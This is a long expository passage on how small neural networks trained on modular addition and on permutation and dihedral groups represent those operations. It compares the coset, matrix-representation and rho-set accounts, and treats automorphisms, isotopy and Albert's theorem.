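*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) uses this relabelling to compare neurons from different networks. Neurons at frequencies 14 and 17 look different when plotted against the tokens in numerical order. The paper's remapping procedure reorders the tokens so that each neuron's wave has frequency 1.

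They assume what they call a simple neuron, which has a single frequency f and meets the phase condition. The remapping depends on a number d, the step size:

$$d = \left(\frac{f}{g}\right)^{-1} \bmod \frac{n}{g},\qquad g=\gcd(f,n)$$

Here gcd(f, n) is the greatest common divisor of f and n. If f and n share no factor, g is 1 and d is simply the number that undoes multiplication by f. Reading off the neuron's response at token dx and plotting it at place x then gives

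$$\cos\frac{2\pi f\,(dx)}{n} = \cos\frac{2\pi x}{n}$$

In words, tokens that are d apart in number become neighbours. (The 2025 definition, as printed, runs the other way and would turn frequency f into f². The version that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues give in their later paper, which replaces the pair (a, b) with (da, db), produces frequency 1.)

McCracken and colleagues illustrate the procedure with three neurons at modulus 59. One is from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a network without attention, and the other two are from the "pizza" and "clock" transformers that Zhong and colleagues had released. They fix b = 5 and plot each neuron's input as a varies. The MLP neuron has frequency 14, so its step size is 38, because 14 × 38 = 532 is one more than 9 × 59. The three curves oscillate at different rates before remapping, but afterwards each has a single hump and they look alike. The later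 paper does the same with whole circuits from the two transformers, at frequency 17 for the pizza and 21 for the clock, which gives step sizes of 7 and 45.

The algebra guarantees that the remapping turns a pure wave at any of these frequencies into a wave at frequency 1. The plots show that real neurons from three kinds of network are close enough to pure waves for this to work. McCracken and colleagues describe the remapping as an isomorphism. At a prime modulus it maps the group to itself, so it is an automorphism. With n = 66 and f = 11, the formula gives g = 11 and d = 1, and the remapping sends each class of eleven tokens to one place on a circle of six, so it is no longer a relabelling of the original group.

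At a prime modulus, training should not favour some frequencies over others, because the initial weights and the training pairs are both chosen at random without regard to which token is which. Relabelling everything in a training run by an automorphism therefore gives an equally likely run, with all its frequencies multiplied by the same number. In their data from 100,000 MLPs trained with different random seeds at modulus 89, each frequency turned up about equally often, roughly 10,000 times.

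### Approximate cosets

McCracken and colleagues argue that MLPs and transformers of every depth they tried carry out one common algorithm, which they describe in terms of cosets. A coset here is a set of elements that leave the same remainder modulo some divisor of n. Modulo 6, for example, the cosets for remainders modulo 3 are {0, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 5}. A neuron whose frequency shares a factor with n responds equally to all members of a coset.

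At a prime modulus there are no such sets, apart from single elements and the whole group. A neuron still responds similarly to tokens that are a few steps of size d apart, and McCracken and colleagues call a run of such tokens an approximate coset:

$$\{c-k_1d,\ \dots,\ c-d,\ c,\ c+d,\ \dots,\ c+k_2d\}$$

At modulus 7 and frequency 3, the step size is 5, and going one step each way from 1 gives {3, 1, 6}, which are the right answer and the two wrong answers closest to it in the table above. In the pizza transformer, a neuron with frequency 15 at modulus 59 repeats every 59/15 ≈ 3.93 tokens, so if it responds strongly to a token, it also responds strongly to the tokens 4 above and 4 below. *Interpreting Modular Addition in MLPs*, a forum post, describes neurons in much the same way, with the example of a neuron that is active when a is about 1 and b is about 2 modulo 5 and then favours every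 answer near 3 modulo 5.

The researchers prove that simple neurons in the first layer are active only on approximate cosets, and that neurons in later layers are active on combinations of them. The theorem alone is weak evidence for their account. They acknowledge in the appendix that any sinusoidal function satisfies it, because the definition was made to fit. The sets can also be very large. In the paper's example of a neuron with frequency 11 at modulus 67, the wave is positive on 33 of the 67 elements. The case for the account therefore depends on how well simple neurons describe real ones.

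The proposed algorithm, the "approximate Chinese remainder theorem", uses a modest number of random frequencies. For each frequency, neurons with different phases pick out different approximate cosets containing the answer, and the algorithm adds up all their outputs. As in the 66 example, each circuit fails to rule out some wrong answers, and combining the circuits rules them out. But a circuit in the exact theorem discards information, so it cannot represent all n elements distinctly. At a prime modulus, every circuit contains the whole group and ranks the right answer first by itself, and the other frequencies only increase the right answer's margin.

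### How many frequencies a network needs

McCracken and colleagues estimate that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus n. A wrong answer is hard to distinguish from the right one only if the two lie close together on nearly every circle. Each additional random frequency reduces the number of such answers by a roughly constant factor, so a few times log n frequencies are enough to eliminate them all.

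Their theorem models the score of each answer as an equally weighted sum of m cosines with random frequencies. It states that, with probability at least ρ, the right answer leads every other by more than δm provided that

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1}$$

With ρ = ½ and δ = π/e³ ≈ 0.16, this reduces to m > ln n. For modulus 113, ln n is 4.7, so five frequencies suffice, which is also the number Nanda and colleagues found. The result is better read as a good estimate than as a guarantee, because the proof replaces cosines with parabolas and approximates factorials. It is described in the appendix as a heuristic.

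The measurements agree with it. The researchers counted frequencies in MLPs with moduli from 3 to 4,999 and in transformers with moduli from 7 to 4,013, and logarithmic curves fitted the counts closely. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, a later abstract by Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, reports that the clock and pizza designs follow the same curve with nearly identical constants. The 100,000 runs at modulus 89 also fit the pattern. Each of the 44 frequencies appeared about 10,000 times, which gives an average of 4.4 per network, close to ln 89, which is 4.5.

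The one clear exception is MLPs with a single hidden layer and one-hot inputs, which learn every available frequency. Adding a second hidden layer or a trainable embedding sharply reduces the number of frequencies learned, and McCracken and colleagues say they do not know why.

### How far the common account holds

McCracken and colleagues' main test of the simple-neuron model was to replace neurons with their fitted waves and see whether the network still worked. They tested networks with one to four layers, training ten for each combination of learning rate and weight decay. MLPs kept 100% accuracy over a large range of settings, even with the neurons in every layer replaced. In transformers, first-layer neurons fitted the model well, but later layers also needed terms in a + b. In a separate comparison of 500 one-layer networks for each design and width at modulus 59, a single wave described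 the neurons better in wider networks.

In about a quarter of runs at moduli 89 and 91, the researchers found neurons that don't fit this pattern because they mix several frequencies, often multiples of one number. They call these fine-tuning neurons. In the network where they tested them, deleting a whole group of these neurons hardly changed the network's accuracy.

McCracken and colleagues also offer an explanation for the embeddings that Zhong and colleagues could not account for, which form lines and other curves instead of circles. Researchers usually plot pairs of an embedding's main directions of variation against each other. If both directions belong to the same frequency, the plot is a circle. If one belongs to frequency 35 and the other to frequency 8, the plot is a tangled looping curve, even though each frequency still has its own circle. McCracken and colleagues show this in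 detail for one network at modulus 91. Non-circular embeddings are therefore much weaker evidence against the rotation account, though a single network can't establish that every odd shape arises this way.

The evidence on composite moduli is harder to reconcile. Across 5,000 networks at modulus 66, all designs favoured frequencies that give exact cosets, and McCracken and colleagues call this strong evidence that networks tend towards behaving like the Chinese remainder theorem. At modulus 91 (7 × 13), frequencies sharing a factor with the modulus were no more common than others in 100,000 MLPs, and the researchers say this uniformity led them to the idea of approximate cosets. If both a preference and its absence count as support, their theory doesn't sharply predict which frequencies a network will learn. The size of the factors may explain the difference, though nobody has tested this.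 At modulus 66, frequencies 22 and 33 leave only three and two classes respectively, and networks that learned them used noticeably fewer neurons for them. At modulus 91, no circuit leaves fewer than seven classes.

Whether all this is one algorithm depends partly on what counts as an algorithm. Zhong and colleagues used the word for what a single circuit does with its two points. McCracken and colleagues use it for the strategy of the whole network, which allows individual circuits to be either clocks or pizzas. They kept the claim of a common algorithm when they published their paper at NeurIPS 2025.

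Other researchers still use the older distinction between clocks and pizzas. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), which compares networks trained with different learning rules at modulus 31, uses distance irrelevance to tell them apart. Its networks score between 0.976 and 0.990, far above the 0.6 cutoff below which Zhong and colleagues classed a network as a pizza.

McCracken and colleagues conjecture that exact or approximate cosets will appear in networks trained on any group. McCracken, Ayestas Hilgert and colleagues (2026) take a first step beyond cyclic groups in *Interpreting deep neural networks trained on elementary $p$ groups reveals algorithmic structure*. An element of an elementary p-group is a list of remainders modulo the same prime, and the group adds lists entry by entry. The researchers report that neurons in networks trained on these groups are active only on coset structures,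 and that the networks learn a multidimensional version of the Chinese remainder theorem.

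## Permutation groups and other groups that are not cyclic

S₅ is the group of the 120 rearrangements of five objects, and the order in which they are combined matters. For example, swapping the first two objects and then the second and third gives a different result from doing the swaps in the opposite order. Rotations of a plane cannot reproduce this, because two rotations give the same result in either order. A network trained on S₅ therefore needs a richer structure than a circle, and researchers have disagreed about what it uses.

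*Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) uses the same task and the same 40% training share. S₅ has 14,400 ordered pairs, so 8,640 are left for testing.

### Larger matrices in place of rotations

Chughtai and colleagues proposed an algorithm that works for any finite group and any representation ρ. The embedding turns the tokens a and b into the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b). The hidden neurons multiply these to form ρ(ab). The unembedding holds ρ(c⁻¹) for every candidate c and gives c the score

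$$\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(ab)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big)=\mathrm{tr}\,\rho(abc^{-1})$$

This is the character test again, since abc⁻¹ is the identity exactly when c = ab. The final step needs no nonlinearity, because the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹) is a weighted sum of the entries of ρ(ab), with the entries of ρ(c⁻¹) as weights.

Each rearrangement in S₅ can be written as a 5×5 matrix of zeros and ones. These matrices all fix the vector (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), and removing that direction leaves a four-dimensional irreducible representation, called the standard representation. The trace of a rearrangement's matrix in this representation is the number of objects the rearrangement leaves in place, minus 1. The score of a candidate c is therefore the number of objects that c and ab send to the same place, minus 1.

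S₅ also has a one-dimensional sign representation. It assigns +1 to a rearrangement made from an even number of swaps and −1 to one made from an odd number. Multiplying the standard matrices by the sign gives a second four-dimensional representation, the sign-twisted standard. The score of a candidate under each of them depends only on what kind of rearrangement abc⁻¹ is:

| What abc⁻¹ does | Standard | Sign | Sign-twisted standard |
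|---|---|---|---|
| nothing (c is correct) | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| one swap | 2 | −1 | −2 |
| two separate swaps | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| a cycle of three | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a cycle of three and a swap | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| a cycle of four | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| a cycle of five | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The sign representation is not faithful, so it gives the same top score to 60 candidates. Frequency 33 has the same problem for modulus 66. The sign representation still helps when combined with the standard representation, which alone gives the right answer a lead of 2. With equal weights, the two together give the right answer 5 and the best wrong answer 2, a lead of 3.

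### The evidence from S₅

The main network that Chughtai and colleagues analysed had 128 hidden neurons and used only the standard and sign representations. Their traces accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the network's scores. Replacing the scores with this fit lowered the test loss by 70%.

The weights were just as sparse. Of 120 possible independent directions, 17 were enough for each embedding matrix, with 16 for the entries of the standard matrices and one for the sign. These directions also covered 94% of the unembedding. Of the hidden neurons, 119 worked only with the standard representation, seven only with the sign, and two never fired. After a change of basis, the researchers could read the 4×4 matrices for ab from the neurons' activations with a mean squared error below 10⁻⁸.

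Deleting parts of the activations supports the same interpretation. Removing the part that carried the standard matrix for ab raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than the 4.79 a network gets by treating all 120 answers as equally likely. Removing the sign part raised the loss only to 0.0009.

The evidence is weakest for the multiplication step. In the neurons for the standard representation, the matrix for ab accounted for only 11.3% of the variance, while the matrices for a and b separately accounted for 77%, although deleting those parts did not hurt performance. Chughtai and colleagues explained the multiplication by ReLU neurons only for the sign representation, where it is easy, and left the 4×4 case largely unexplained. If the signs s and t are each +1 or −1, then |s + t| − |s − t| = 2st, and two ReLU neurons can compute each absolute value.

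The trace formula also fits S₅ less well than it fits cyclic groups. In four runs of the same design, it explained between 39% and 85% of the variance in the scores, so the main network is at the top of the range. For the cyclic group of 113 elements, it explained 93% to 98%. The researchers attribute the shortfall to ReLU multiplying matrices only approximately.

### The coset account

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) examines networks trained on S₅ and S₆ and gives a different explanation, that the neurons detect cosets. In these groups, a coset is the set formed by multiplying every member of a subgroup by one fixed element. For example, the 24 rearrangements in S₅ that leave object 1 in place form a subgroup. Its left cosets sort all 120 rearrangements by where they send object 1, and its right cosets sort them by which object ends up in place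 1.

In Wu and colleagues' restatement of the account, a neuron's weights for the left input are nearly constant on the right cosets of some subgroup, and its weights for the right input are nearly constant on the left cosets of a matching subgroup. The two weights cancel when the product ab lies in a particular set, such as all the rearrangements that send object 1 to place 2. The unembedding gives members of that set lower weights than everything else, so when ab is outside the set, the neuron can fire and lower the scores of the answers inside it. With enough neurons, every answer except ab has its score lowered by some of them.

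This account describes individual neurons well but leaves much of the circuit unexplained. Wu and colleagues point out that many choices of weights cancel on the right set, but some of them would make a poor network because the sum could also be near zero for products outside the set. The account also does not explain why each neuron uses only one irreducible representation, since a function that is constant on cosets generally mixes several. The matrix account has the opposite problem, because it does not predict cosets. Interventions such as swapping the two embeddings do not distinguish the accounts either, because they had similar effects on networks trained on addition modulo 53, where the only subgroups are the identity and the whole group.

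### Vectors that the matrices shuffle

Wu and colleagues found a structure in the weights that produces both patterns. They call a finite set of vectors a ρ-set if the representation's matrices permute them. The simplest ρ-set for the standard representation of S₅ has five evenly spaced vectors, one for each object, and ρ(a) moves the vector for object j to the vector for object a(j). The ρ-set they extracted from the weights of a network trained on S₄ formed the corners of a tetrahedron. The one from a network trained on A₅, the group of the 60 even rearrangements of five objects, formed the corners of an icosahedron.

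A complete circuit has at least one neuron for every ordered pair of vectors in the set, which makes 25 for the standard representation. All of these neurons share one further vector, and sharing it amounts to giving each object a number, t₁ to t₅. Let ab mean "first b, then a". The neuron for the pair (i, j) receives

$$t_{a^{-1}(i)} - t_{b(j)}$$

Here b(j) is the place where b sends object j, and a⁻¹(i) is the place from which a sends an object to i. If ab sends j to i, these are the same place, and the neuron receives zero. Its output weights lower the answers that send j to i, relative to the others. This is the neuron from the coset account, with its weights specified.

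The total is easy to work out. Candidate c loses ReLU(t_{a⁻¹(c(j))} − t_{b(j)}) for each object j. Over the five objects the differences inside the ReLU add up to zero, so their positive parts come to half the sum of their absolute values. Apart from a constant, the score is

$$-\tfrac12\sum_{j=1}^{5}\big|\,t_{w(j)}-t_j\,\big|,\qquad w=a^{-1}cb^{-1}$$

The rearrangement w leaves everything in place exactly when c = ab, so the correct answer loses nothing, and every other answer loses something if the five numbers are all different.

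Suppose the numbers are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. If w swaps objects 1 and 2, the candidate loses 1, and if w swaps objects 1 and 5, it loses 4. The trace formula would give these two candidates equal scores. With these numbers, the trace accounts for 53% of the variation in the circuit's scores. Averaging over every way of assigning the five numbers to the objects gives the trace exactly, up to scale and a constant, so a network that adds several circuits with different numbers would come closer to the trace. This may partly explain why the trace formula fitted some S₅ networks so much better than others.

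Wu and colleagues also connect the two earlier observations by proving that a neuron's weights come from a ρ-set in this way exactly when they involve only one irreducible representation and are constant on cosets. The ρ-set account adds an explanation of how the neurons fit together.

### Turning explanations into proofs

Wu and colleagues compared the explanations by how much each one helps prove that a network is accurate. An explanation should allow a proof that takes less computation than running the network on all 14,400 input pairs. Their program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, and calculates the smallest margin by which the right answer outscores any other. It then bounds how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. Wherever the margin exceeds that bound, the real network must be right. In the ρ-set version, the idealised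 scores depend only on a⁻¹cb⁻¹, so the program can find the margin from a single pair of inputs.

They trained 100 networks on S₅, with these results:

| Method | Mean accuracy guaranteed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Running every pair | 100% | 2.20 s |
| ρ-sets | 50.4% | 0.75 s |
| Cosets | 0% | not given |

The ρ-set proof guaranteed an average accuracy of 50.4%, with nearly 100% for about half of the networks and nothing for most of the rest. On inspection, 45 of the 100 networks did not fit the account. In some of these, the neurons did not share one set of numbers, and those networks also tended to have a higher loss and larger weights. In others, neurons were missing for some pairs of vectors. For the 55 networks that fit, the guarantee averaged 91.7%.

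A guarantee of 0% does not refute the coset account. To turn the account into a proof, the researchers had to assume the worst case wherever it does not specify the weights, and they acknowledge that some of those assumptions may have been more pessimistic than necessary. The result does show that the account omits details that the network's accuracy depends on. The timings somewhat understate how long the ρ-set method takes, because they exclude finding the ρ-sets. Finding them includes a clustering step that the researchers call fragile; they ran it several times for each network and kept the best result.

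The ρ-set account does worse on other groups. It failed to fit 48% of the networks trained on S₄ and 78% of those trained on A₅, mostly because pairs were missing. Failures on A₅ are to be expected, because the smallest ρ-set for its three-dimensional representations has 12 vectors, so a complete circuit needs 144 neurons. The four networks without attention that Chughtai and colleagues trained on A₅ all learned at least one of these representations with only 128 hidden neurons in total, so those circuits cannot have been complete. Wu and colleagues speculate that such networks approximate the full sum, much as neurons with scattered phases approximate an average around the circle.

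### Renaming the five objects

The identity that relates one frequency to another has a counterpart for every group. If φ is an automorphism and ρ an irreducible representation, then assigning the matrix ρ(φ(x)) to each element x gives an irreducible representation too. Writing this new representation as ρφ, and the trace score as S, we have

$$S_{\rho}\big(\varphi(a),\varphi(b),\varphi(c)\big)=S_{\rho\varphi}(a,b,c)$$

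For a cyclic group of prime size, φ is multiplication by k, and ρφ is another frequency (or the same one, when k is 1 or −1). In other groups, many automorphisms do not change the representation.

Each element g of a group gives an automorphism that sends every x to gxg⁻¹. It preserves the composition table because (gxg⁻¹)(gyg⁻¹) = g(xy)g⁻¹. Automorphisms of this form are called inner, and all others are outer. In a cyclic group, gxg⁻¹ equals x, so the only inner automorphism is the one that changes nothing. In S₅, an inner automorphism renames the five objects. If g swaps 1 and 2, then gxg⁻¹ is the rearrangement x with the names 1 and 2 exchanged.

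The effect on a representation is

$$\rho(gxg^{-1})=\rho(g)\,\rho(x)\,\rho(g)^{-1}$$

The right-hand side is the same matrix in a different basis, and a change of basis does not alter a trace, so all the trace scores stay the same. S₅ has 120 inner automorphisms, one for each way of renaming five objects, and they preserve the scores of all its representations at once. Combining frequencies at a prime modulus usually reduces the number of possible assignments, but under the trace formula, adding representations of S₅ leaves all 120 available.

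This differs slightly for the ρ-set circuit, where renaming the objects assigns the numbers t₁ to t₅ in a different order. The right answer still gets the highest score, and the circuit is still one for the standard representation, but its scores for wrong answers change. In the example above, exchanging the names 2 and 5 turns the swap that lost 1 into the swap that lost 4.

### Automorphisms that exchange representations

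An outer automorphism can turn one irreducible representation into another. The groups on which researchers have trained networks differ greatly in how often this happens:

| Group | Elements | Automorphisms | Inner ones | Representations that outer automorphisms exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z₁₁₃ | 113 | 112 | 1 | all 56 frequencies |
| D₅₉ | 118 | 3,422 | 118 | all 29 two-dimensional ones |
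| A₅ | 60 | 120 | 60 | the two three-dimensional ones |
| S₅ | 120 | 120 | 120 | none |
| S₆ | 720 | 1,440 | 720 | three pairs |

D₅₉ consists of the 59 rotations and 59 reflections of a regular 59-sided polygon. Its two-dimensional representations are numbered by frequency, as for a cyclic group. At frequency k, a turn of one step becomes a turn of k steps, and the reflections change to match. The automorphism that sends one step to k steps carries frequency 1 to frequency k, and since 59 is prime, such automorphisms connect all 29 frequencies. Changing k to −k requires an outer automorphism in a cyclic group, but an inner one does it in D₅₉, because conjugating by a reflection reverses the direction of turning.

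A swap g of two objects is an odd rearrangement, so it is not in A₅, but the map x → gxg⁻¹ is still an automorphism of A₅, and it is not inner. A₅ has two three-dimensional representations, both of which represent its elements as rotations of an icosahedron. A cycle of five objects that is a 72° turn in one representation, with trace 1.62, is a 144° turn in the other, with trace −0.62. The outer automorphisms exchange these two traces.

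S₆ is the only group of all rearrangements of n objects that has outer automorphisms. They exist because its elements rearrange a second set of six things. The 15 pairs that can be formed from six objects can be sorted into five groups of three non-overlapping pairs in exactly six ways, and rearranging the objects rearranges these six sortings. A single swap of two objects exchanges the six sortings in three pairs. An outer automorphism therefore turns a single swap into a triple swap. The traces of the four five-dimensional representations show what follows:

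| Representation | One swap | Three swaps | One 3-cycle | Two 3-cycles | 6-cycle | 3-cycle and swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3 | −1 | 2 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Its partner | −1 | 3 | −1 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| Sign-twisted standard | −3 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Its partner | 1 | −3 | −1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

An outer automorphism exchanges the first two columns with each other, and likewise the middle two and the last two. On every other kind of element, each representation has the same trace as its partner. So the outer automorphisms exchange the standard representation with its partner, and the sign-twisted standard representation with its own partner. They also exchange the two ten-dimensional representations, but leave each of the two nine-dimensional ones and the sixteen-dimensional one unchanged.

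When an automorphism connects two representations, networks should learn them equally often, for the same reason that training favours no frequency at a prime modulus. There are too few S₆ runs to test this. Chughtai and colleagues trained four networks without attention. All four learned the standard representation and one they label 5d-b, three learned the sign-twisted standard representation, and two learned 5d-a. These counts fit the symmetry if 5d-b is the partner of the standard representation, but the paper does not give the matrices that the labels refer to. All four of their transformers learned 5d-b and none learned the standard representation. That looks uneven, but two of the four have almost identical measurements throughout and may not be independent.

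### Choices that no relabelling connects

An automorphism can only rearrange the traces of a representation among the group's elements, so it cannot turn one representation into another with a different list of traces. In S₅, a single swap has trace 2 in the standard representation, and no element has trace 2 in the sign-twisted one. Networks that learn these two representations therefore differ by more than the names of their tokens, and they rank wrong answers differently under every assignment of tokens to group elements. An answer that differs from the correct one by a single swap is the closest error for the standard representation and the furthest for the sign-twisted one.

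Combinations of representations can also differ in this way, even if each member is a relabelling of the others. Two of the transformers that Chughtai and colleagues trained on D₅₉ used three frequencies each: 1, 15 and 23 in one, and 20, 22 and 26 in the other. An automorphism that takes frequency 1 to 20 takes 15 and 23 to 5 and 12. If it takes 1 to 22, the other two go to 24 and 25, and if it takes 1 to 26, they go to 23 and 8. No automorphism therefore turns the first network's set into the second's. The 3,654 possible sets of three frequencies fall into 126 families of 29, and relabelling can only turn a set into members of the same family.

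The researchers found that networks with the same architecture and task learned different representations from run to run. They took this as evidence against strong universality, the hypothesis that similar training always produces the same circuits. Some of the variation follows from symmetry alone, because a training procedure that treats all tokens alike can't consistently favor one three-dimensional representation of A₅ over the other. The variation in S₅ is stronger evidence, because symmetry doesn't relate its different representations.

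Networks trained on S₅ learn some representations more often than others, which puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. Over 50 runs, the sign and standard representations appeared most often, the sign-twisted standard and the two five-dimensional representations were less common, and the six-dimensional one never appeared. Dimension cannot explain why the standard representation appeared more often than its twisted version, since both have four dimensions. Performance would favor the twisted version, because the right answer leads by 3 there and by only 2 in the standard one.

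Wu and colleagues attribute the preference to circuit size. The standard matrices shuffle five vectors. The twisted matrices sometimes also negate them, so their smallest ρ-set contains the five vectors and their negatives. A complete circuit then needs 10² = 100 neurons instead of 25.

| Representation of S₅ | Dimension | Smallest ρ-set | Neurons in a complete circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4 | 5 | 25 |
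| First five-dimensional | 5 | 6 | 36 |
| Sign-twisted standard | 4 | 10 | 100 |
| Second five-dimensional | 5 | 10 | 100 |
| Six-dimensional | 6 | 20 | 400 |

The published table gives 12 vectors for the second five-dimensional representation, but it also lists a 12-element subgroup that fixes one of them, which implies 120/12 = 10 vectors. The sign has its own smaller circuit, which needs only two neurons and the constants added to the scores.

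Circuit size accounts for both ends of the ranking. The representations that need the fewest neurons are the most common, and a complete six-dimensional circuit would not fit into 128 neurons. Size accounts less well for the middle, where the 36-neuron representation appeared about as often as the two that need 100. Lack of room is probably not the whole explanation, because Chughtai and colleagues varied the hidden layer from 32 to 256 neurons and saw no noticeable effect on which representations the networks learned. Their transformers had 512 hidden neurons, and of the four trained on S₅, two learned the standard representation and two learned its sign-twisted version.

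## The view that embeddings and unembeddings settle the operation

The symmetry described so far applies to circuits considered without their tokens. In a complete network, the embeddings attach a particular token to each point on each circle, and the unembedding does the same for the answers. On one view, these assignments settle which operation the network represents, because they give every pair of inputs a definite output and the operation is whatever the resulting token table lists.

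Chughtai and colleagues describe the embeddings and unembeddings of their networks as memorised lookup tables. They drew no conclusion from this about what a network represents, but the description suits this view. Each table has one row of numbers per token, and the hidden computation receives only the rows. In their four attention-free networks for the cyclic group of 113 elements, the frequencies the networks used explained an average of 99.5% of the variance in the left embedding, 99.4% in the right embedding and 98.1% in the unembedding. A row therefore contains little more than a position on each of a few circles.

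### No unchecked cases

In 1982 the philosopher Saul Kripke described an alternative to addition called "quus". It gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise. If someone has only added numbers below 57, all their past answers fit quus as well as they fit plus. Kripke asked what fact about such a person makes it true that they meant plus. The puzzle arises because addition has infinitely many cases and each person has worked through only finitely many.

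A network for modulus 113 has only 12,769 possible input pairs, so a computer can run them all. Any function on these tokens that agrees with addition modulo 113 on every pair is addition modulo 113. The training data alone would not rule out a quus. If the training set contains 30% of the pairs, a huge number of functions match addition on those pairs but differ from it on at least one of the remaining 8,900 or so. Running the network on the remaining pairs shows which function it computes.

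Modular addition differs from ordinary addition much as quus does. Modular and ordinary addition agree on the 6,441 pairs whose sum is below 113 and disagree on the other 6,328. Someone who tested the network only on small numbers could not tell which of the two it computes, but the full table shows it.

A possibly unwelcome consequence of this view is that a network which had memorised all 12,769 answers would represent the same operation as one that combines rotations, because the two would have the same token table.

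### Turning addition into subtraction

The best argument for the view comes from a small change to a trained network with separate embeddings for its two inputs. The change swaps row 1 of the right embedding with row 112, row 2 with row 111, and so on, so each token b gets the row that belonged to −b. This replaces every circle with its mirror image. The left embedding, the hidden computation and the unembedding stay the same. The new network handles (a, b) exactly as the old one handled (a, −b), so it outputs a − b instead of a + b.

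With modulus 7 and frequency 1, the right embedding puts 5 at (−0.22, −0.97) before the reflection and at (−0.22, 0.97) after it, which is the old position of 2. Given 3 and 5, the circuit therefore adds 3 and 2 and outputs 5. This is the correct difference, because 3 − 5 = −2, which is 5 modulo 7.

This works for real networks as well as idealised ones. Each score in the new network is one that the old network gave to a different pair, so if the old network got 99% of sums right, the new one will get 99% of differences right. The hidden computation and the frequencies are the same in both networks, so the embedding determines whether such a network adds or subtracts.

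Reflection is one case of a more general change. Suppose the left embedding gives token a the row that belonged to ua, the right embedding gives b the row of vb, and the unembedding gives c the row of qc, where u, v and q are nonzero whole numbers modulo a prime p. The network then answers with the token c for which

$$ua + vb = qc \pmod p$$

Here are some of the results for modulus 7:

| u | v | q | Operation | Answer for 3 and 5 |
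|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | a + b | 1 |
| 1 | 6 | 1 | a − b | 5 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | a + 2b | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | half of a + b | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | a + b | 1 |

For p = 113, there are 112³ = 1,404,928 ways to choose the three multipliers. The operation depends only on u/q and v/q, so these choices yield 112² = 12,544 different operations. One of them is addition, which results whenever u, v and q are equal.

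The argument depends on the network's design. A transformer like the one Nanda and colleagues analysed uses the same embedding for both inputs, so reflecting it negates both and gives −a − b. If the hidden computation also treats the two positions alike, the network must give the same answer to (a, b) and (b, a), so rearranging the embedding's rows cannot make it subtract. Transformers can still learn subtraction, as Power and colleagues showed, but with a shared embedding, something in the hidden computation has to distinguish the first input from the second. The difference between adding and subtracting then no longer lies in the lookup tables alone.

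### Isotopy and Albert's theorem

Multiplication is only one way to rearrange rows. The rows of each of the three tables can be shuffled into any order. If α, β and γ are the three shuffles, the network outputs the c for which α(a) + β(b) = γ(c).

This is an isotopy, also called an isotopism. Clavier (2012), in *About the autotopisms of abelian groups*, defines an isotopism from one group to another as three one-to-one maps that satisfy

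$$\alpha(x) * \beta(y) = \gamma(x\cdot y)$$

where the dot is the first group's operation and the star is the second's. If all three maps are the same, the isotopism is an isomorphism. Kotlar (2013), in *Computing the autotopy group of a Latin square by cycle structure*, describes the same thing in terms of a composition table, where one map permutes the rows, another the columns and the last one the symbols inside.

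An isotopy can turn a group into something that is not a group. Subtraction modulo 7, for example, is not associative, since (3 − 5) − 1 is 4 but 3 − (5 − 1) is 6. Every isotopy does preserve the property that each symbol appears exactly once in each row and each column of the operation table. A table with this property is a Latin square, and its operation is called a quasigroup. A quasigroup with an identity element is a loop.

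A. A. Albert introduced isotopy for quasigroups in the 1940s. In *Quasigroups. II* (Albert, 1944), he recalls proving that every quasigroup is isotopic to a loop. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Principal isotopy* entry calls this result "Albert's theorem". Others use the name for a different result, which is the one relevant here: every loop isotopic to a group is isomorphic to that group. *A direct proof of Albert's theorem* proves it in a few lines. Every group is a loop, so isotopic groups are isomorphic.

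For modular addition, the reasoning goes as follows. Suppose that shuffling the rows has produced an operation ∗ with an identity e. Rename the tokens so that the output map γ changes nothing. Then x ∗ y = A(x) + B(y) for some one-to-one maps A and B. Putting e in place of y gives x = A(x) + B(e), and putting e in place of x gives y = A(e) + B(y). Therefore

$$x * y = x + y - s,\qquad s = A(e)+B(e)$$

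The operation ∗ is addition with s in the role of zero. Adding s to every label turns ordinary addition into ∗, because (x + s) ∗ (y + s) = (x + y) + s. If s = 3 and the modulus is 7, then 3 ∗ 6 = 6 and 5 ∗ 6 = 1.

Shuffling the rows of a network's lookup tables can produce subtraction or halved sums, but by the theorem, any group it produces is the original group with its elements renamed. No shuffle turns a network for addition modulo 4 into one for multiplication modulo 8 on 1, 3, 5 and 7, or a network for S₅ into one for addition modulo 120. With 113 tokens, the theorem excludes no groups, because every group of that size is cyclic. So the hidden computation fixes at most the type of group, and the lookup tables determine the operation.

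"At most" is needed because the boundary between the lookup tables and the hidden computation depends partly on how one describes the network. Wu and colleagues note that in a network with one hidden layer, each embedding occurs only as a product with the weight matrix that follows it, so they merge the two into a single table. This leaves only adding two rows and applying ReLU between the tables, and these steps are the same for every group. Under that division, even the type of group depends on the numbers in the tables. Albert's theorem still limits the effect of rearranging the existing rows. A supporter of the view can accept either division, since the operation depends on the tables in both.

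### Rearrangements that change no answers

Different lookup tables can give the same operation, as the last row of the multiplier table shows. If one automorphism rearranges all three tables, every frequency is multiplied by the same number and every correct answer stays correct. For example, suppose each token a in Nanda and colleagues' transformer gets the row that belonged to 8a, in both the embedding and the unembedding. The five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 become 1, 54, 11, 3 and 36, counting mirror images as the same, and the token table is still that of addition.

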